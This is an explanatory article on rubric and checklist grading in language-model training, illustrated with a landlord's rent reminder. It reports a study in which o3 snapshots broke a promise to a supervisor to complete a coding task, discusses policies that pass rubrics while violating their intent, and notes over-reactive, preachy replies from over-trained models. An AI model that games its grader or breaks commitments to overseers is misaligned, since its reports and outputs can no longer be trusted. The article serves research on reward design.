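# Rubric and Checklist Grading as a Way to Hold AI Training to the Intended Reading of Instructions

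## Why the reading of an instruction can shift when an AI judge grades the training

Rubric and checklist grading is a way of training large language models, the systems behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A second AI model, the judge, scores the answers of the model being trained against a list of short, explicit requirements, called items, and the scores guide the training. A person or, often, another model writes the list for each instruction. A rubric is a set of items with weights or grades. The simplest kind is a checklist, which has yes/no items for a single instruction.

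Developers use rubric and checklist grading mainly where no program can check an answer, as in writing, advice and conversation. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) points to rubric-like criteria in the technical reports for four Chinese model families, Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4, though the companies document the practice only in part. Developers are drawn to the method partly because they hope written requirements will hold training to what an instruction's writer meant. Without those requirements, the judge has no fixed statement of that meaning to grade against.

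### How a grade becomes a reward

Suppose a landlord types, "Remind the tenants, briefly and kindly, that rent is due on Friday. Don't mention late fees." In training, the model, which researchers call the policy, writes several answers. The judge receives the instruction with one answer at a time and returns a number, such as 7 out of 10, called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the policy slightly to make high-reward answers more probable and low-reward answers less probable, and moves on to the next instruction. This process of raising the reward by trial and adjustment is called reinforcement learning.

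The policy gets only a number from the judge. If the judge interprets "kindly" as calling for an effusive greeting, effusive greetings become more common, even if the landlord who gave the instruction meant something else. People are unlikely to notice this during training. The method in *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), for example, uses a dataset of 130,000 instructions and needs no human annotation.

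Two training procedures recur in this literature. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced, samples several answers to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline for judging each one. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), from *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023), trains the policy on pairs of answers, one marked better and the other worse, without a reinforcement-learning stage.

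Both procedures work by comparison. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that under GRPO, an answer's value depends entirely on how it compares with the other answers to the same prompt. A judge that scores every answer two points too low therefore does no harm, because the average also falls by two points. A judge does harm when it ranks the wrong answer first, and one that misreads the instruction will do this repeatedly.

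### A broad principle and an unrecorded reading

The problem is easiest to see where the judge applies a general rule. *Constitutional AI* (2022) describes an early system of this kind, which Anthropic built to make an assistant less harmful without human labels for harmlessness. The researchers wrote 16 principles, and for each comparison the judge received a conversation, two candidate replies and one principle drawn at random. Under one principle, the judge had to choose the less harmful reply, guided by what "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say".

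The researchers took the probabilities that the judge assigned to the answers "A" and "B", scaled them to add up to one, and used the result as the label, without requiring an explanation. They collected 182,831 labels this way and added 135,296 human comparisons of helpfulness. They then trained another model on the combined data to score single replies, and used its score as the reward.

An AI judge's label of 0.8 in favour of reply A does not record what the judge took "harmful" to mean. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) points out that a model applying the rule "minimize harm" may count only physical harm, or emotional and reputational harm too, and may switch between the two unpredictably. The paper's tests of five judge models on rules of this sort found frequent disagreement. It also reports a conversation in which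 GPT-4 ran an elevator under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, the first of which forbids harm to humans. When a passenger said that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown, the model shut a couple inside for their own safety. Although the wording of the law had not changed, the model later let them out, reasoning that longer confinement risked doing more harm than good.

In one variant of the Anthropic system, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, which gives a human reader something to inspect. But the label was still a probability, and the reasoning never entered the reward. The researchers limited that probability to between 40 and 60 per cent because the written reasoning made the labels so confident that the policy learned to give extreme responses.

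With too much training, the policy responded too harshly to harmful requests or added comforting boilerplate to most of its replies to them. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it firmly rejected the idea and then assured the user, "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." A friendly person might say this to someone in distress, but the judge had evidently been rewarding it far more widely. One remedy was to rewrite some principles to discourage over-reactive and accusatory replies, which meant stating something the researchers had taken for granted.

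Anthropic has since replaced its list of standalone principles with a long document, announced in *Claude's new constitution*, that gives the reasons behind the behaviour the company wants. Claude still ranks possible responses for training, now using that document, so a model's reading of a broad text still affects what its successors learn.

### Interpretive drift

The intended reading of an instruction is what its author meant by it, which usually goes beyond the words. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith et al., 2026) asks Claude to take requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for "a word that means happy" may want several. It also asks Claude to consider the goal behind a request and the standards a user wouldn't think to state, such as keeping to the programming language already in use. Our landlord presumably wants the rent on time and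 tenants who don't feel threatened, though the instruction mentions neither.

In interpretive drift, the reading of an instruction that training rewards moves away from the intended reading. Two published terms are similar. Shan and Shao use "semantic drift" for a change in what a criterion means during training while its text stays the same. They name three causes: the policy's answers change and give the criterion a new context, the policy learns to satisfy the letter of the criterion while violating its spirit, or developers keep retraining the judge. They present this as their own synthesis of the literature, and the measure they propose for it has not been tested. *PromptOps* (2026) uses "judge drift" for a fixed judge that agrees less with the intended human evaluation as the cases it grades change. Both terms describe changes over time, but interpretive drift can also be complete before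 the first training step, if whoever turns the instruction into a grade has misread it.

Drift differs from inability. A weak policy may lose count and write 95 words when it is aiming for fewer than 80, and more practice under a sound reward should help. With drift, the policy can write what the landlord wanted, but training rewards something else more, so more practice makes matters worse. Sampling many answers is a rough way to tell them apart. If some answers fit the intended reading and the judge ranks them below the rest, the grading is at fault.

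*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model able to keep a promise may still break it, depending on what it has been taught its grader rewards. Researchers from Apollo Research and OpenAI took snapshots of OpenAI's o3 model from a reinforcement-learning run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. They trained copies of each snapshot further on one of two sets of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty; in the other, these preferences are reversed. Each copy then faced a coding task that it could complete only by breaking an explicit promise to a supervisor. The late snapshot broke the promise 87% of the time after training on documents in which the grader rewards completion, and 9% of the time after training on those in which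 it rewards honesty. For an earlier snapshot, the figures were 40% and 24%. Inability cannot explain the 87%, since the same snapshot nearly always kept the promise after training on the other documents. The grader was not misreading an instruction, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about drift in how instructions are read. It suggests that a gap between what a grader rewards and what people want can matter more as training goes on.

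### The case for written items

The proposal is to interpret the instruction once, in writing, before grading starts. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* argues that a judge that gives one overall grade, a holistic score, must decide for itself which aspects of an answer to consider, whereas a checklist reduces its job to specific yes/no questions. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call such items atomic, because the judge answers "whether" rather than "how much". For example, "Is this reminder under 80 words?" leaves almost no room for interpretation, unlike "Is this reminder brief?", and a program can count the words.

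Written items also exist before anyone applies them, so the landlord could read them and object. They can stay word for word the same throughout training and for every answer the policy produces, whereas the Anthropic judge of 2022 formed a new reading in each comparison. If the policy picks up a strange habit, developers can look for the item that rewards it. Askell and colleagues generally prefer good judgment to strict rules, but they grant that clear rules offer transparency in advance, make violations easier to identify and do not depend on the good sense of whoever follows them. Even a badly written item has an advantage over a judge's private reading, because somebody can find the mistake and correct it.

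### The case against

The rubric generator (the person or model that writes the items) has to read the instruction and can misread it just as the judge could. In the checklist paper, one model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, both wrote the checklists and graded the answers. If that model misinterprets "kindly", having it write a checklist before grading does not correct the error.

A checklist that misreads an instruction may do harm, because the wrong item pushes the policy in the same direction every time. A judge whose readings vary will sometimes reward the wrong answer and sometimes the right one, so part of the error should cancel out over many updates.

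A checklist can also let bad answers pass. The checklist paper requires that a response be acceptable if and only if it earns a "yes" on every item. Writers can fairly easily list things that every good answer must do, but to guarantee that every answer that does them is good, they must also foresee the bad answers. Askell and colleagues include this among the costs of rules, which often fail to anticipate every situation. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) write in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* that rubric rewards "remain proxy objectives", because training pushes the policy to pass the rubric as the judge applies it, regardless of the rubric's intended aim.

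### The landlord's checklist

A plausible checklist for the landlord's instruction has four items, each weighted by importance from 0 to 100, as in the checklist paper.

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| Says that rent is due on Friday | 100 |
| Is under 80 words | 60 |
| Greets the tenants and says please | 40 |
| Does not contain the words "late fee" | 80 |

The policy writes two replies. Reply A is kind throughout but 95 words long, so it fails the length item and passes the others. Reply B reads: "Hello all. Please remember that rent is due on Friday. Late payment will have consequences." It names the day, is far below 80 words, includes a greeting and a "please", and does not contain the words "late fee", so it passes every item and scores higher than A.

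Most landlords who had asked for a kind reminder would be dismayed to see B sent. The request to leave out late fees was surely meant to avoid threatening anyone, and B threatens the tenants with something vaguer and possibly worse than a fee. Yet GRPO would make replies like B more probable, and DPO would record B as the better of the pair. The policy was able to write a kind message, since it also wrote A.

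A reading can go wrong in four places, and the checklist offers an opening at each.

- **The wording of the items.** "Don't mention late fees" has become a ban on two words, and "kindly" has become a greeting and a please.
- **What the items leave out.** None of them concerns threats or the tone of the message as a whole.
- **The judge's verdict on each item.** If a reply says "rent is due at the end of the week", one judge may accept that as Friday and another may not.
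- **The weights.** The landlord asked for "briefly and kindly" in one breath and gave no numbers, but on this list a friendly note that runs long loses more than a curt one with no greeting.

Mahmoud and colleagues make a similar distinction in their experiments, separating the training judge's errors from limitations in the rubric's design. To isolate the judge's errors, they have a panel of stronger judges mark the same answers with the same items and weights. This comparison can expose a bad verdict, but not a bad item, a missing item or a misplaced weight, because the panel uses the same rubric. Even the best judge, given the landlord's four items, would pass reply B on all of them.

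## How an instruction is turned into a checklist

How well a checklist screens out messages like reply B depends heavily on what the rubric generator is given. It may get only the instruction, or it may also get sample answers, a model answer or a written principle. Each of these brings in somebody's reading of the task, but none of the automatic methods involves consulting the landlord.

### From the instruction alone

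The simplest method is to give a language model the instruction and ask for a list of yes/no questions. Cook and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as TICK and used the lists to check and improve a model's answers rather than to train it. Where the instruction has a gap, the model writing the checklist either guesses what was meant or leaves the same gap in the checklist. In the landlord example, "Is the message kind?" is faithful to the instruction, but the judge still has to decide what "kind" means, just as it would without a checklist.

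*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* warns that items written from the instruction alone may do little more than repeat it. *RubricHub* (2026) reports that such items are also often generic, invented or unrelated to the answers that models actually give, a problem it calls rubric drift. Both papers respond by showing the generator some answers.

### From answers that fall short

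The checklist paper calls for checklists that are comprehensive, covering most of the relevant aspects of quality, and natural, with every item following from the instruction. Bad answers pass when a list is not comprehensive, and good answers fail when it is not natural. Items should also be objective, so that a judge or a program can verify them, and atomic, so that each concerns one aspect of the answer. These two properties make grading more reliable, which matters because rewarding a bad answer often does more harm in reinforcement learning than failing to reward a good one. The requirements can conflict. For example, "under 80 words" is more objective than "brief" but less natural, since the landlord never gave a number.

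The paper's own method, called candidate-based, counts something as a requirement if an answer would fail without it. Four small models, the largest with 7 billion parameters, answer the instruction, producing answers of varying quality. A model with 72 billion parameters then reads the instruction and the answers, writes a checklist of the ways an answer could fail, and gives each item a weight. The checklist is still a guess at what the user meant, but it is based partly on examples of failure.

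The researchers applied this method to instructions from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with AI models. Some of the checklists are very short. For "make a sentence with 'dense'", the two items are whether the text contains the word and whether it is a coherent, grammatical sentence. "The word 'dense' has five letters" passes both, though someone learning English presumably wants a sentence that shows what the word means. Other checklists add requirements that the user didn't state. One user asked how dyspraxia, a coordination disorder, affects incident command in the fire service. The checklist requires the answer to cover several effects and to be concise, which are both reasonable guesses at what the user wanted.

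To compare the two methods, the researchers used each one to write checklists for the 500 instructions in the InFoBench benchmark. They rated the checklists for 50 instructions themselves and had GPT-4o rate the checklists for all 500.

| | Candidate-based, rated by researchers | Direct, rated by researchers | Candidate-based, rated by GPT-4o | Direct, rated by GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred overall (%) | 56.0 | 38.0 | 51.2 | 40.6 |
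| Atomicity | 90.0 | 68.0 | 99.0 | 98.6 |
| Comprehensiveness | 82.0 | 74.0 | 64.8 | 69.2 |
| Objectiveness | 91.9 | 88.5 | 89.7 | 88.9 |
| Naturalness | 93.9 | 94.9 | 85.1 | 88.0 |

Both checks favour the candidate-based lists overall, though the margin in the researchers' own check was 28 instructions to 19. The researchers found a large gain in atomicity, while GPT-4o found almost none. The researchers rated the candidate-based lists as more comprehensive and GPT-4o rated them as less so, yet the paper describes the trends as consistent in direction. The 50 instructions came from the benchmark's easy set, so each check may be right about the instructions it covered, but it remains unclear whether sample answers help a generator cover more of what matters. The direct lists scored slightly higher in both checks on naturalness, the measure closest to the intended reading.

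The researchers wrote one item themselves and added it to every training checklist, because policies in early runs sometimes produced a high-level overview of the answer instead of the answer. This "universal requirement" has the maximum weight. To meet it, a response must address the request directly, without off-topic material, and suit the context, whether professional, friendly, formal or neutral. The item is neither atomic nor objective. It would probably catch the threat in reply B, but only because it leaves the judge to decide whether the tone is suitable.

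### The tenants' reminder, written both ways

Suppose the four sample answers to the landlord's instruction are a 150-word letter, a note saying that rent is due "soon", a draft that ends with "[Your name]", and a curt message that has no greeting and warns of "penalties" for late payment. The two methods might then produce these lists.

| From the instruction alone | From the instruction and the sample answers |
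|---|---|
| Does the message say that rent is due on Friday? | Does the message name Friday as the day rent is due? |
| Is the message brief? | Is the message under 80 words? |
| Is the message kind? | Does the message greet the tenants? |
| Does the message avoid mentioning late fees? | Does the message avoid any mention of fees, penalties or consequences? |
| | Is the message free of unfilled placeholders? |

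The list on the left follows the instruction almost word for word, and a sensible judge could use it well. That judge would probably fail reply B as unkind, and might or might not accept reply A's 95 words as brief. Another judge could decide both points differently, and nothing on the list would show that the second judge was wrong.

With the list on the right, the judge has less to decide. Reply B now fails, but only because one of the samples contained a threat to the tenants and the generator wrote an item against it. Without that sample, the item might well have covered only late fees, and B would have passed the whole list. The greeting item is also there by chance. The curt message was a bad reply that lacked a greeting, so the generator added an item requiring one, though a text message can be kind without it. The greeting is now the only part of the list that reflects "kindly".

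### From a reference answer

Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give the generator one good answer instead of several mixed ones. Their questions are medical and scientific, and the reference answers, which come with the datasets, stand in for expert guidance. The prompt asks GPT-4o or o3-mini for 7 to 20 items that a non-expert could apply without looking anything up. The lists average 7.5 items, close to the minimum. Each item has one of four labels:

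- Essential items are critical facts or safety checks, and an answer that misses one is invalid. Their weight is 5.
- Important items cover key reasoning, completeness or clarity, with a weight of 3 or 4.
- Optional items cover helpful style or extra depth, with a weight of 1 or 2.
- Pitfall items describe common mistakes or omissions, with a weight of −1 or −2.

With this method, the reference writer's reading of a question can become the standard. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a man with severe metabolic acidosis, a dangerous excess of acid in the body, in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 milliequivalents (mEq), then recommends about 150 mEq as a prudent start. The rubric lists recommending about 150 mEq as an Essential item. Although the generator is instructed to use the reference "only as guidance", an answer that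 argued for a different cautious dose would fail one of the two most heavily weighted items.

When the reference answer omits something the question asks about, the generator has to rely on the question. One chemistry question asks how well boric acid dissolves in two liquids and how "immulcifiers", apparently a misspelling of "emulsifiers", could affect solubility. The one-sentence reference answer does not mention them, but the rubric repeats the apparent error in an Important item that requires an explanation of how immulcifiers could modify solubility.

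The Pitfall items also show how easily wording can reverse an item's meaning. The Pitfall in the acidosis rubric begins "Does not mention the risks" and describes a bad answer, while the one in the boric acid rubric begins "The answer must not incorrectly assume" and describes a good one, yet both have a weight of −1. The paper explains that its Pitfalls describe good behaviour, so meeting them raises the score, but its prompt requires them to begin with "Does not mention" or "Recommends". A judge that took the acidosis item literally would answer "yes" for a reply that left out the risks.

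### From a better answer and a worse one

*OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) shows the generator two or more answers, tells it which is better, and has it write items that account for the difference. Some items are "hard rules", which state explicit requirements of the instruction. Others are "principles", which describe general qualities such as sound reasoning or a consistent tone. A hard rule can still be open to interpretation. In one example, a user asks for a vivid character described in fewer than two paragraphs. The hard rules include the paragraph limit and also "Use strong imagery and creative language", which is about as open to interpretation as the request itself.

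The same model then judges the answers using the rubric, and the researchers discard any rubric that leads it to choose the less preferred answer. This filter checks that a rubric reproduces the preference, but not that it does so for the right reason. If the better of two reminders is both kinder and shorter, a rubric that mentions only length will still pass.

The reading of an instruction therefore comes largely from whoever or whatever labelled the answers. The paper refers to human preferences, but several of its datasets have machine-made labels. For the scientific and medical questions, two reward models (models that score answers) ranked the candidate answers. For one set of instructions, programs checked whether each answer met the constraints.

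Finally, Liu and colleagues train a smaller generator to write such rubrics from the instruction alone, although the rubrics it learns from also depended on answers. How a landlord should sound when asking for rent is surely a subjective or culturally nuanced point, and the researchers acknowledge that the rubrics may reflect biases in the underlying models and data, particularly on such points.

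*QUBRIC* (2026) contrasts an answer from a stronger model with one from the policy. Its prompt requires the generator to treat content that the two share as "likely essential" and make it a Critical item. This should help with requirements that both answers meet. But if both reminders happen to apologise for the bother, an apology becomes Critical too.

### Whether the generator should see answers at all

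Liu and Wang (2026), who both worked earlier on *OpenRubrics*, argue against deriving items from sample answers in *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence*. They say such items are biased towards those answers and may miss a requirement that all of the answers meet or all of them break. If none of the sample reminders threatens the tenants, or if every one does, comparing them gives the generator no reason to forbid threats. A generator trained on these items may still be biased when it later works from the instruction alone.

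Liu and Wang's own generator is given only the instruction, but it reasons about the task before writing the checklist. It works out what the user wants delivered, which requirements are explicit and how binding they are, what a competent reader would infer, and how an answer could seem relevant but still fail. It is supposed to keep an item only if good answers that differ in substance could meet it. That test should remove the compulsory apology, and thinking about possible failures might identify the veiled threat without any sample answer. A checklist written from the instruction alone can therefore do more than repeat it. Liu and Wang report that their items match experts' items more often than those of two generators trained on contrasts, though the systems also differ in other ways.

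Preference labels still affect which examples the generator learns from, though they never change the wording of an item. The researchers kept a rubric for training only when a judge using it scored the preferred answer higher, which happened in 73% of 41,388 cases. In most of the other cases the judge scored the preferred answer lower, which could mean a fault in the rubric item, the judge's verdict or the preference label.

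In a later stage, Liu and Wang rewarded the generator directly for rubrics that scored the preferred answer higher. On instruction-following prompts, the share of hard rules then fell from 66% to about 53%, and the share of graded qualities rose, because two answers often tie on yes/no rules and the generator got no reward for a tie. So an item can help tell two answers apart even if the user didn't ask for it.

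Sample answers seem most valuable for suggesting failures that a generator would otherwise miss. Whether a suggested failure matters depends only on the instruction and its purpose. The suggestions may also go out of date. *Rubricon* (2026) points out that much of the literature does not test how well a model's rubrics score answers from stronger future models, whose mistakes may be nothing like those of the small models in the checklist paper.

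### From a general principle

Developers can also write checklist items once for a whole class of instructions. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) describes one such method from OpenAI. The researchers started from detailed policies in order to leave an AI judge less discretion than broad guidelines do. The policies covered which requests are unsafe and whether the model should comply, refuse briefly or refuse with more sympathy.

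The researchers split the desired behaviour into yes/no propositions, such as whether a response contains a short apology or judgmental language. They wrote rules that rank combinations of these as ideal, less good or unacceptable. They then marked by hand which propositions were true of 518 sample answers, and tuned the judge's prompts so that its verdicts agreed better with their own. The marked answers show what the researchers meant by "judgmental", which is unclear from the word alone.

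People do most of the interpreting here, much of it before the method begins. Mu and colleagues assume that the relevant stakeholders have already deliberated and agreed on the policies, and they treat designing good policies as outside their scope. If a policy is wrong about what users need, the mistake will carry into training even when the propositions are written carefully.

*QA-LIGN* (Dineen, RRV and colleagues, 2025) leaves more of the question writing to models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o mini drafted questions under three principles: helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. The researchers lightly edited the drafts into 167 questions in 40 groups, which stayed fixed throughout training. Of these, 42 are true/false questions that act as gates, and the rest ask for a grade from A to F. For instance, a harmlessness question may ask whether the reply contains slurs, and an honesty question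 may ask whether the assistant makes clear when it is unsure.

A fixed list contains nothing specific to one instruction. It can include a question about whether a reply follows the user's request, but not one about late fees, so the judge must work out what the landlord meant without help.

### From human experts

Experts can write the checklist items for each case. For HealthBench, a benchmark of 5,000 health conversations, clinicians wrote about 48,000 criteria. Few developers could afford this for every training instruction. Clinical training also helps a great deal in judging what is safe and accurate, but less in judging whether the patient who asked the question wanted reassurance, a diagnosis or a plain number.

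People fill gaps with their own assumptions too. In one of Mu and colleagues' experiments, annotators ranked replies to users who had mentioned self-harm, and some preferred replies that gave a US suicide hotline number, which would not have helped users in other countries. A human-written checklist item requiring that number would have been wrong for those users, even though it was objective and atomic.

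The person who wrote the instruction is best placed to write the checklist items. *Rubricon* lists interactive construction, in which people and models give feedback on the items, as one of five current approaches. The landlord could strike out a wrong item in seconds. But when developers train on a large collection of logged conversations, they can no longer ask the people who typed the instructions.

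### One checklist, several readings

All of these methods grade an answer against a single list, even when the instruction has more than one plausible reading. Shan and Shao make this drawback clearer with a scheme borrowed from Bayesian statistics. General principles act as a prior over possible items, which means they make some items more likely than others before any instruction is seen. The instruction then narrows the possibilities, giving a conditional distribution, P(R | x), which is the probability of each rubric R for the instruction x.

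A generator that writes one rubric returns a point estimate, a single pick from the distribution of possible readings. The survey puts the checklist paper, *Rubrics as Rewards* and *OpenRubrics* in this category. The estimate may be good, but it leaves out the other readings and how likely each was.

Suppose a rubric generator assigns a 70% chance that "Don't mention late fees" means "don't threaten the tenants", and a 30% chance that the landlord only wants fees left out, perhaps because there are none. Reply A is too long and scores 0.8 on a rubric for either reading. Reply B scores 0.5 on a rubric for the no-threats reading and 1 on a rubric for the literal reading. If the generator writes the literal rubric, B wins, even though the generator rated that reading less likely.

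Shan and Shao suggest averaging the reward over the plausible rubrics instead:

reward(x, y) = Σ P(R | x) × reward under R (x, y)

The sum runs over the rubrics R, and y is the answer. Reply A averages 0.8 and reply B averages 0.7 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.65, so A ranks higher. The survey also interprets exploiting rubrics as overfitting to a single estimate, because the policy learns the peculiarities of one list. An answer that depends on a loophole in one rubric should do worse when several are used.

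The survey presents averaging as a hypothesis that still needs testing, and notes that most systems lack the calibrated probabilities a fully Bayesian method would require. A generator's probabilities can also be wrong, just as its items can. If it misses the possibility that a reminder might contain a veiled threat, it can omit the threat from all ten rubrics it writes. The landlord also did not mean a 70/30 mixture of the two readings. Averaging is a hedge for when nobody can ask which one was meant, and it can favour a compromise that suits neither.

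*RubricHub* combines items from several models into one rubric, which may bring in readings that a single model would miss. But an answer must then satisfy every item in the merged rubric. If one model takes "briefly" to mean a 20-word text message and another takes it to mean a short letter with a greeting, an explanation and a signature, it will be hard for the policy to write an answer that passes.

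## How well machine-written checklists capture what was meant

Researchers usually test whether a rubric generator has understood an instruction by comparing its items with ones written by people other than the instruction's author. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison on 1,147 pairs of answers that are hard to tell apart. Judges chose the better answer far more often with the human-written items than with the machine-written ones.

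### One judge, three sets of items

Each pair came from one of three existing datasets, with a label for the better answer. Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult pairs. In some, the instruction implies requirements it doesn't state. For example, an explanation of blockchain for someone's grandparents has to avoid jargon. In others, the worse answer looks better because it is at least one and a half times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident. The rest involve reasoning errors that a reader could miss if the conclusion seemed right.

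For each instruction, two annotators independently wrote yes/no items without seeing either answer. A senior reviewer then merged their lists, keeping only the items they agreed on. Most lists have four to six items, including some requirements that the instruction doesn't state. A walking tour for elderly people, for instance, needs rest breaks and accessible routes.

Each judge then chose between the two answers in each pair without checklist items, with items it had written itself from the instruction, and with the human items. The table gives the percentage of pairs on which the judge's choice agreed with the label. Guessing would score about 50%.

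| Judge | No items | Its own items | Human items | Human items minus its own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4 | 58.0 | 85.3 | 27.3 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8 | 57.8 | 84.9 | 27.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0 | 56.4 | 84.7 | 28.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9 | 59.3 | 84.2 | 24.9 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5 | 54.6 | 82.9 | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3 | 60.4 | 82.5 | 22.1 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2 | 46.7 | 73.4 | 26.7 |

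DeepSeek-v3.2 gained 19 points from checklist items it wrote itself, but five of the seven judges gained less than 5 from theirs. Human-written items then added at least 22 points for every judge. Stronger models had surprisingly little advantage in writing items. Gemini-3-Pro scored 60.4% with its own items, while the much weaker GPT-4o-mini scored 73.4% with human-written ones.

Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) later reran the comparison with their own prompts in *Support Vector Rubrics*. GPT-OSS-120B scored 55.2% with no items, 59.0% with items it wrote itself and 83.1% with the human-written items, so the gap between machine and human items was again large. GPT-5.4 did slightly worse with its own items (60.3%) than with none (61.1%).

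### Longer lists and second attempts

Sampling more rubrics for each instruction did not close the gap. When Zhang and colleagues tried it, GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini-3-Flash's stayed at around 57%. Having the models revise their items changed accuracy by at most one percentage point. By contrast, adding two randomly chosen human-written items raised Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy to 75.4%, and adding eight raised it to 85.3%.

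The researchers compared the machine-written lists with the human lists item by item to see what the machine-written ones lacked. They tested five published ways of prompting a model to write checklist items.

| Method | Items per instruction | Human items recovered (%) | Items matching no human item (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3 | 74.1 |
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4 | 54.1 |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4 | 76.2 |
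| OpenRubric | 15.4 | 47.5 | 72.6 |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8 | 68.7 |

Auto-Rubric and OpenRubric produced about three times as many items as the annotators but still missed more than half of the items the annotators wrote. CheckEval, which recovered the most of these items, starts from general criteria that people chose.

### Two reversed verdicts

One user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries into queries for MongoDB, a database that does not use SQL, and wanted the code "to handle all the cases". The human-written checklist items require the answer to acknowledge that this is unrealistic, state which cases it covers and supply code for those. The machine-written items accept "all cases" as a requirement. They also add requirements the user never mentioned, such as a particular parsing library and design pattern.

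One reply offers a partial converter and claims that it handles everything, so a user who relied on it would discover its limits only when a query failed. The other admits that full coverage isn't feasible and proposes a converter for a limited set of queries. This honest reply wins under the human-written items but loses under the machine-written ones, which fail it for being incomplete. The generator interpreted "all" too literally and the rest of the request too loosely.

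Another user typed "120000 for 30 year what will be the savings". The human-written checklist requires the reply to notice that details such as the interest rate are missing and to ask for them instead of calculating from a guess. The machine-written checklist checks the arithmetic at whatever rate the reply assumes, so a reply that assumes 3% passes and one that asks for the rate fails.

The prompt doesn't give the interest rate or say whether the deposit is made once or every year. At 3%, a single deposit of 120,000 grows to about 291,000 in 30 years, whereas 120,000 deposited every year grows to about 5.7 million, so a correct calculation for the wrong plan wouldn't help the user. Still, the human-written checklist items are stricter than they need to be. A reply that gave both figures, stated its assumptions and asked for the real rate would break the rule against guessing, though many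 users would prefer it to a reply that only asked a question.

### Refusals that the instruction does not ask for

The gap is widest in safety, which accounts for about 80 of the pairs. Gemini-3-Flash agreed with the label on about 90% of these pairs when it used the human-written items, but on only 25% to 29% when it used its own, depending on the prompting method. In one pair, the instruction is to write a lingering description of a real singer's headless body. The human-written items require a concise, respectful refusal, while the machine-written items require vivid detail.

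Zhang and colleagues conclude that models often lack the safety awareness to propose such requirements. But in the rerun by Sun and colleagues, GPT-OSS-120B scored 60.0% on the safety pairs with no checklist items and 48.8% with items it wrote itself. Its list apparently left out something about when to refuse that the model could apply without a list.

The omission may be due to the generator's task, which was to turn an instruction into requirements. The person who asked for the description surely meant what they typed. The annotators were applying a general principle about what an assistant should refuse, which even a perfect reading of the instruction would not reveal. Giving the generator the developer's safety policy as well, like the policies behind OpenAI's rule-based rewards, might close much of this part of the gap.

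### Mistakes that remain with human items

Even with the human items, no judge in the original study did better than 85.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute the shortfall partly to real ambiguity about which answer is better and partly to judges misapplying the items. They describe four kinds of error:

- A judge notices that an answer fails an essential item and chooses it anyway. One item required a complete replacement for a piece of code, but the judge picked an answer that supplied only a patch, because it explained the problem better.
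- A judge counts how many items each answer passes, although some items matter far more than others. Asked for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback, both replies failed on the quarterback, and the judge chose the one that had passed four items out of five.
- Both answers pass every item, and the judge makes up a tie-breaker.
- The task is impossible as stated, and the judge picks whichever answer looks more workable instead of enforcing the items on scope.

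The fourth error's example is the SQL instruction again. The judge chose a reply whose code compiled but whose conversion steps were only comments, and Zhang and colleagues count this as a mistake. If these are the same two replies as before, Zhang and colleagues count the same choice as correct elsewhere and describe the reply's code as functional. Even people who have written down the checklist items can find it hard to decide which answer is better.

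To separate faults in the items from faults in the grading, two people and Gemini graded 100 of the pairs with both the human items and items written by Gemini. The table gives the percentage of correct choices.

| Grader | Human items | Gemini's items |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92 | 61 |
| Gemini | 83 | 54 |

On these pairs, at least, bad items do much more damage than bad grading. Switching to Gemini's items lowered either grader's score by about 30 points, while switching from human graders to Gemini lowered it by only 7 to 9.

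### Human items as a standard

The human-written items are clearly better at picking out the preferred answer, but that does not by itself show that they capture what each instruction's author meant.

The researchers deliberately collected pairs in which the longer or more polished answer is the worse one, so a judge that scores 39% on them without items isn't worse than a coin toss in general. AI judges also helped pick out the pairs with reasoning errors, which may have favoured pairs that models handle badly. The gap of 22 to 28 points is therefore a poor guide to how often a generator misreads an everyday instruction.

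An item that matches no human item is not necessarily wrong either. Zhang and colleagues call such items hallucinations, but their matching rule was strict. The matching model had to reject an item that was much broader than the human one or would pass a different set of answers, so "under 80 words" would not match "brief". The reviewer had also removed human items that the annotators did not agree on, so a generated item that matched only a removed one would count as unmatched.

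The researchers had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each checklist item was. It gave the lowest rating, for invented or irrelevant requirements, to 17.9% of machine-written items and 10.1% of human-written ones. A much larger share of machine-written items, 54% to 76%, matched no human-written item. This suggests that many unmatched items are reasonable requirements that the annotators left out, although the model's rating is itself only one interpretation of the instructions.

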